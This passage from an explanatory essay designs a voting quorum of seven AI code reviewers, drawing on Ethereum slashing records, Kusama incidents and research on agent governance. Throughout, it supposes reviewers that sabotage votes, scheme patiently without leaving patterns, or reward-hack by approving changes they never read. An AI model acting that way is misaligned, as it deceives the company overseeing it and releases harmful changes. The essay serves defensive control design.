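Contradictions are the right target because the sets of reviewers who approve conflicting releases must overlap. If two conflicting releases each carried five signed approvals from the seven reviewers, at least three reviewers must have signed both, and anyone who compared the signatures could name them. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) describes the general property, accountable safety, which means that after a safety violation, a cryptographic proof identifies at least f violators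 and, except with negligible probability, no honest participant. The proof can show that a validator's key signed twice but not the reason it did.

Ethereum bases the penalty partly on how many validators offend at about the same time. eth2book's *Slashing* describes the rules in force in 2023, under which an offender lost 1 ETH at once. Eighteen days later it lost a further percentage of its deposit, which was three times the percentage of all deposits held by validators slashed in the surrounding 36 days. If those validators held a tenth of all deposits, each lost about 30 per cent of its own, and if they held a third, each lost everything. A third is also roughly the share that must double-vote before two conflicting blocks can both become final. An isolated offender lost only the first ETH and some smaller charges, because the network rounded the second penalty down to a whole number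 of ETH.

Slashing would not help the company with its main problem. Five reviewers that approve a harmful change have not signed conflicting messages, so no pair of signatures proves that they did anything wrong. A successful attack can also put the penalty in doubt. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) points out that a validator may lose its deposit in one finalised version of the ledger and keep it in another.

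### Whom slashing has caught

*Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counted 248 slashings up to 15 May 2023, 230 for conflicting votes and 18 for conflicting proposals. Rated's *Slashings* gives a running total of 573 slashed validators, and the most recent date among the leading offenders is March 2026. These slashings fell on 151 different days, and Rated's *Summary Statistics* defines "discrete slashing events" as the number of such days.

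Benjamin Edgington writes in eth2book that, as far as he can determine, all of Ethereum's slashings but one happened because operators ran the same validator key on two machines, perhaps to have a backup, and the machines signed different votes. The exception was an attack. He may not have updated this judgement for the latest cases, but four incidents with published explanations support it.

| Date | Operator | Validators slashed | Cause |
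|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Staked | 75 | Switched off a safeguard against double signing while trying to improve performance |
| April 2023 | RockLogic | 11 | Duplicated its validator keys |
| October 2023 | Launchnodes | 20 | Started a backup site while the first site could still sign |
| September 2025 | Ankr | 39 | Started a second copy during maintenance |

The explanations come from The Block's *Seventy-five Eth2 validators got slashed this week due to a bug*, Izzy's *Post Mortem* on RockLogic, Lido's *Post Mortem* (2023) on Launchnodes and SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025) on Ankr. These mistakes account for 145 of the 573 slashed validators, compared with one validator known to have attacked. SSV Labs also reported that another validator was slashed on the same day as Ankr's, and it had not fully explained why that validator double signed. In a larger case than any of these four,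 the network slashed nearly 100 new validators run by the firm Bitcoin Suisse over almost two hours in November 2023. DL News covered it in an article about preventing accidental slashing.

Launchnodes had no sensible reason to take the risk. Lido's *Slashing prevention* tells operators that being offline is not a slashable offence. By the figures in Lido's account, an idle validator loses about 0.14 ETH in penalties and missed rewards over 36 days, so the 1 ETH penalty cost as much as eight months offline, and Launchnodes was trying to avoid a few hours. An operator that had weighed the two would have waited, which suggests that the existing penalty was large enough and that a bigger one would not have prevented the mistake.

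The one known attack, in April 2023, fits the rational assumption well. Validators can sell the right to fill a block through an intermediary called a relay, which reveals the block's contents after the validator signs a short summary. According to Flashbots' *Post mortem* (2023), the attacker signed an invalid summary and the relay revealed the contents anyway. The attacker used them to build a different block, which took about $20 million from automated traders. A validator's whole deposit was worth about $58,000 at the time, so even the maximum penalty could not have deterred anyone with this opportunity.

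A designer who leaves a profitable move open cannot assume that the law will punish whoever uses it. US prosecutors charged two brothers over the episode and put the sum at $25 million. In November 2026 a judge acquitted them, ruling that prosecutors had not shown that exploiting the software bug amounted to fraud, as The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports.

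This record doesn't establish whether slashing deters attacks. The list of offenders would consist almost entirely of people who made mistakes whether slashing had deterred every other would-be attacker or nobody had wanted to attack. Edgington argues for abolishing the initial penalty because, in his view, it has only punished small stakers for setting up their machines badly. But large operators have paid it too, since Rated attributes 243 of the slashed validators to entities with more than 5,000 keys and 227 to individuals.

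Penalties that grow with the number of offenders are harshest for shared faults. Kusama, a sister network of the blockchain Polkadot, slashed 115 validators belonging to one operator because a software upgrade had made them all unresponsive at once. *Slashing Event in Kusama*, the operator's own account, attributes the penalty to the number that were unresponsive together. Such a rule would punish seven copies of one reviewer that misread the same line as if they had conspired. But it also gives operators a reason to avoid running everything on the same software.

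Kusama also shows why an appeal procedure is useful. In July 2020, software bugs there erased some validators' records of what they had signed, and the validators signed the same blocks again after restarting. The network's council voted to reverse the penalties, according to Polkadot's *GRANDPA Equivocation and sysinfo Process Collection Results In Slashing on Kusama Network*. The company needs a similar procedure, partly because its own records may be wrong. *Don't Trust, Verify* found that recording errors on a leading Ethereum data site had made more than 75 per cent of slashable acts appear to have gone unpunished.

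### Penalties on the operator

If the reviewers ignore penalties in tests, the company can instead penalise a supplier, which does respond to money and can choose a better model, test it longer or withdraw it. The deterrence condition then applies to the supplier, with gains and penalties measured in dollars. Suppose a supplier saves $2 per review by substituting a cheaper model. If the company audits 10 per cent of votes and an audit exposes the substitution half the time, the penalty must be at least 2/(0.1 × 0.5) = $40 per exposed review.

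Some Ethereum operators have taken on such losses even where the protocol did not require it. The deposits behind Launchnodes' validators belonged to users of Lido, a service that pools customers' ether, so the users would have lost the money. Launchnodes paid them 25.663 ETH within a day and promised to cover the remaining losses. Staked likewise promised to compensate its customers for about 18 ETH. Polkadot's *Offenses and Slashes* sets out rules under which both validators and their backers, the people who stake money on them, lose between 0.01 and 100 per cent of their stake, depending on the severity of the offence. Backers therefore have a reason to choose careful operators.

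A penalty on the supplier gives it a reason to look for scheming reviewers and compensates the company if it fails to find one, provided the supplier can pay. A deposit held in advance covers losses up to the size of the deposit. The penalty doesn't deter a scheming reviewer, which may not care what happens to the supplier. If the company builds and runs all seven reviewers itself, fining the operator only moves money between the company's own departments, so the penalty has to fall on a responsible manager or be left out of the guarantee.

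Somebody also has to be able to trace each agent to its operator. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) studies SAGA, a system that does this for agents with many owners. Its central service, the Provider, ties every agent to a person whose identity it has verified and enforces each owner's rules about which agents may contact which. SAGA's designers assumed that agents may misbehave arbitrarily but trusted the Provider. If attackers take over the Provider, they can register users without verifying them, and those users' agents can do harm with no one to hold liable.

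### What has to hold whatever the motive

Laws and colleagues compared several ways to protect the Provider, and their results suggest how much each slows the system. Running it on replicas that must agree on every operation, as in PBFT, gave the strongest protection but cut throughput on the most common requests to about 1 per cent of the original system's. Watching the servers' logs for signs of tampering kept about 95 per cent of the throughput, and having a few agents send test requests and check the answers kept about 85 per cent. A hybrid that reserved full replication for the most privileged agents had response times as low as twice the original.

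Monitoring and auditing detect most attacks but don't prevent them. This is acceptable for damage that the operator can repair, but much less so for a leak of passwords, since finding and replacing the compromised machine doesn't make the passwords secret again. The company can likewise use audits for changes where it could undo a mistake and prevention for the rest.

Suppose the company handles 1,000 changes a month, 50 of which affect access rights, logging or the deletion of data. An engineer checks those 50 before release. After the votes on the other 950 ordinary changes, the company picks 95 of them at random and audits all seven votes on each. That makes 145 engineering checks a month, and each reviewer faces a 10 per cent chance of an audit on any ordinary change.

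The release program can enforce the remaining rules without judging anyone's motive. It counts one vote per reviewer, rejects any change with fewer than five approvals, and blocks any release that would switch off the logging or let a reviewer edit audit records. A useful condition from He and Yu is that each vote should identify the change and the evidence and policy the reviewer used. The program can then refuse to combine approvals based on different versions of the evidence.

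The throughput lost to replication is a smaller problem for the company than for SAGA. SAGA's service answers thousands of requests a second and can't easily give up 99 per cent of its throughput. The company's vote counter receives only seven votes per change, so the same loss would hardly affect it.

### When caution stops everyone from approving

Penalties also affect whether agents are willing to approve anything. *An Economic Model of Consensus on Distributed Ledgers* (Halaburda, He and Li, 2021) examines this by keeping the Byzantine nodes of a classical protocol and making all the others rational. A randomly chosen leader sends a signed message to as many of the other nodes as it likes, and the recipients may forward it. Each node that has the message then decides whether to commit to it, that is, add it to its own copy of the ledger.

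A rational node that commits receives a reward R if nearly all the other rational nodes also commit, and incurs a penalty c if they don't. A node that does not commit gets 0. Sending and checking messages does not reduce a node's payoff, so nodes have no incentive to skip this work. The rational nodes cannot assign probabilities to the Byzantine nodes' actions, and they plan for the worst case.

Halaburda and colleagues found that there is always an equilibrium in which no node commits, however large the reward, because a node that committed alone would only pay the penalty. There are also equilibria in which the nodes reach consensus, but only if R is high enough compared with c. In these, a rational node commits only if it has received a number of messages within a certain range, since any other number suggests that the leader is Byzantine. Even a small chance that the network randomly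 loses messages can prevent consensus, because each node cannot be sure what the others have seen or what they think it has seen.

In a simplified calculation, a node that could assign a probability π to success would commit only when πR ≥ (1 − π)c, or π ≥ c/(R + c), where R is the reward and c is the penalty. The required probability rises from 50 per cent when the penalty equals the reward to 90 per cent when the penalty is nine times the reward.

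If the company audits its reviewers' votes against the code, their position is easier because no reviewer's penalty depends on the others. But the same arithmetic applies to each reviewer's confidence in its own judgement. Suppose a reviewer gets 1 for a correct approval and 0 for not approving. Audits that check only whether a vote was right needed a penalty of at least 200 to make reading the code worthwhile. With that penalty, a reviewer would approve only when it was 99.5 per cent sure, so good changes would rarely get five approvals. The company avoids this by penalising reviewers for skipping the work, which they can control, rather than for reaching the wrong verdict after doing it.

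### Choosing the quorum

With seven reviewers and a trusted release program, the quorum depends on how often each reviewer errs and how many might be sabotaging the vote. The next table assumes that each sound reviewer misjudges 10 per cent of changes, independently of the others. The two saboteurs in the right-hand columns approve every harmful change and no good ones.

| Quorum | Harmful changes released, no saboteurs | Good changes blocked, no saboteurs | Harmful changes released, two saboteurs | Good changes blocked, two saboteurs |
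|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.27% | 0.27% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.018% | 2.6% | 0.86% | 41% |
| 6 | 0.0006% | 15% | 0.05% | 100% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 52% | 0.001% | 100% |

A quorum of five is better than four whenever the company takes sabotage seriously. With five, two saboteurs can block 41 per cent of good changes, but only by rejecting one after another, and the company can notice that and replace them. A harmful release, which the larger quorum makes less likely, may go unnoticed for months. If the company were sure that there were no saboteurs, a quorum of four would guard equally against blocking good changes and releasing harmful ones.

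All these figures are too optimistic if the reviewers share errors, because no quorum in the table stops a mistake that all seven make.

### The seven reviewers under each assumption

The company can now write out three versions of the design. Each version uses seven reviewers and the trusted release program, and reading a change properly lowers a reviewer's utility by 1. An audit exposes 80 per cent of skipped readings and wrongly blames 20 per cent of careful reviewers.

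| | Arbitrary faults | Rational deviation | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may deviate | Any two, in any way | All seven, each alone and only for gain | Any two in any way, and the other five for gain |
| What the company must know | That no more than two will be faulty on the same change | What the reviewers want, and that penalties reach them | Both, though only five reviewers need to respond to penalties |
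| Quorum | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Audits | None for the guarantee itself, but some to test the bound of two | All votes on 10% of changes, chosen at random | The same, plus a check of every high-risk change before release |
| Penalty for skipped reading | None | 20 | 20, or a fine on the supplier |
| What it guarantees | Two saboteurs and two mistaken approvals together cannot release a harmful change | Each reviewer does best to read every change | The protection against two saboteurs, and a reason for the other five to read |
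| Which agents break it | Seven reward hackers that all learned to approve unread | A schemer, or a reviewer that reads carefully and misunderstands | Five reviewers with one hidden aim or one blind spot |

The penalty of 20 leaves a margin above the 16.7 that the deterrence condition requires when audits sometimes blame careful reviewers.

The rational version could work with fewer reviewers, because its incentives are the same for one reviewer as for seven. The only reason to have more is to catch honest mistakes. Its lower quorum makes it vulnerable if the assumption of rationality is wrong. With one saboteur among the seven, the share of harmful changes released rises from 0.27 to 1.6 per cent.

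In the arbitrary and mixed versions, the bound of two is credible only if no model runs more than two of the seven reviewers, which requires at least four models. The mixed version also depends on the trusted release program. Without it, seven reviewers using the protocol by Aiyer and colleagues for Byzantine, altruistic and rational nodes could withstand only one Byzantine reviewer.

The company should probably build the mixed version, since it has to expect both shortcuts and sabotage. If tests show that the reviewers ignore penalties, and the company cannot hold any supplier liable, the design should omit the penalty. It is then the arbitrary version with extra audits, and the company has to find another way to stop reviewers from voting on changes they haven't read, for example by refusing votes from reviewers that have not opened every changed file.

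### Testing again after a change

Staked's slashings followed a performance upgrade, Ankr's followed maintenance, and the Kusama operator's 115 validators failed after new software was introduced. After any update to a model, a prompt or a shared tool, the company should therefore measure again how often the reviewers err together and whether they respond to penalties. When it sets the quorum from the new measurements, it should use the upper end of each estimated error rate, as He and Yu recommend, because the average could be too low if the reviewers happened to make few errors in the tests.

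An update to a shared tool can affect all seven reviewers at once. The company can update two reviewers first and leave the other five on the old version, so that a bad update affects at most two votes. Launchnodes similarly restarted its remaining validators in stages after the slashing, beginning with 10, then adding 90 and then 400 while it watched for problems.

### Common mistakes and how they show

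If copies have been wrongly counted as independent reviewers, they will tend to approve the same harmful changes. If each reviewer erred independently on 10 per cent of harmful changes, five or more would approve the same one about once in 5,700 cases. The chance of seeing this at least once in a test of 100 harmful changes would be below 2 per cent, so a single case is good evidence that the reviewers share a weakness.

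After the company starts fining reviewers for wrong verdicts, rejections and late votes increase, but the error rate doesn't change. The reviewers that handle the hardest changes pay the most. Nearly all known causes of slashing on Ethereum are mistakes, even though the rule covers only provable contradictions. A fine for wrong verdicts would cover far more honest behaviour.

If the company is right about the reviewers' aims, reviewers should skip reading most often when changes are long and tedious, and less often as the penalty rises. The assumption is suspect if the penalty makes no difference, or if bad approvals cluster on changes with a common effect, such as weaker monitoring. However, a patient schemer leaves no such pattern before it acts.

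Requiring all seven approvals sets the quorum too high, because more than half of good changes then fail even when nobody is faulty. Staff with deadlines will use the emergency route that bypasses the reviewers, so the share of releases that take this route is worth tracking.

The company could stop counting reviewers that don't vote, but this can push the faulty share past the one-third limit even if no more reviewers become faulty. If two of its seven reviewers are faulty and it drops two sound ones for being slow, the faulty share rises from 29 to 40 per cent. Ethereum has a similar rule, first triggered in May 2023, which reduces the voting power of unreachable validators when the network can no longer finalise blocks. *Byzantine Attacks Exploiting Penalties in Ethereum PoS* (2024) shows that Byzantine validators can exploit this rule to gain more voting power than the protocol can safely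 allow them.
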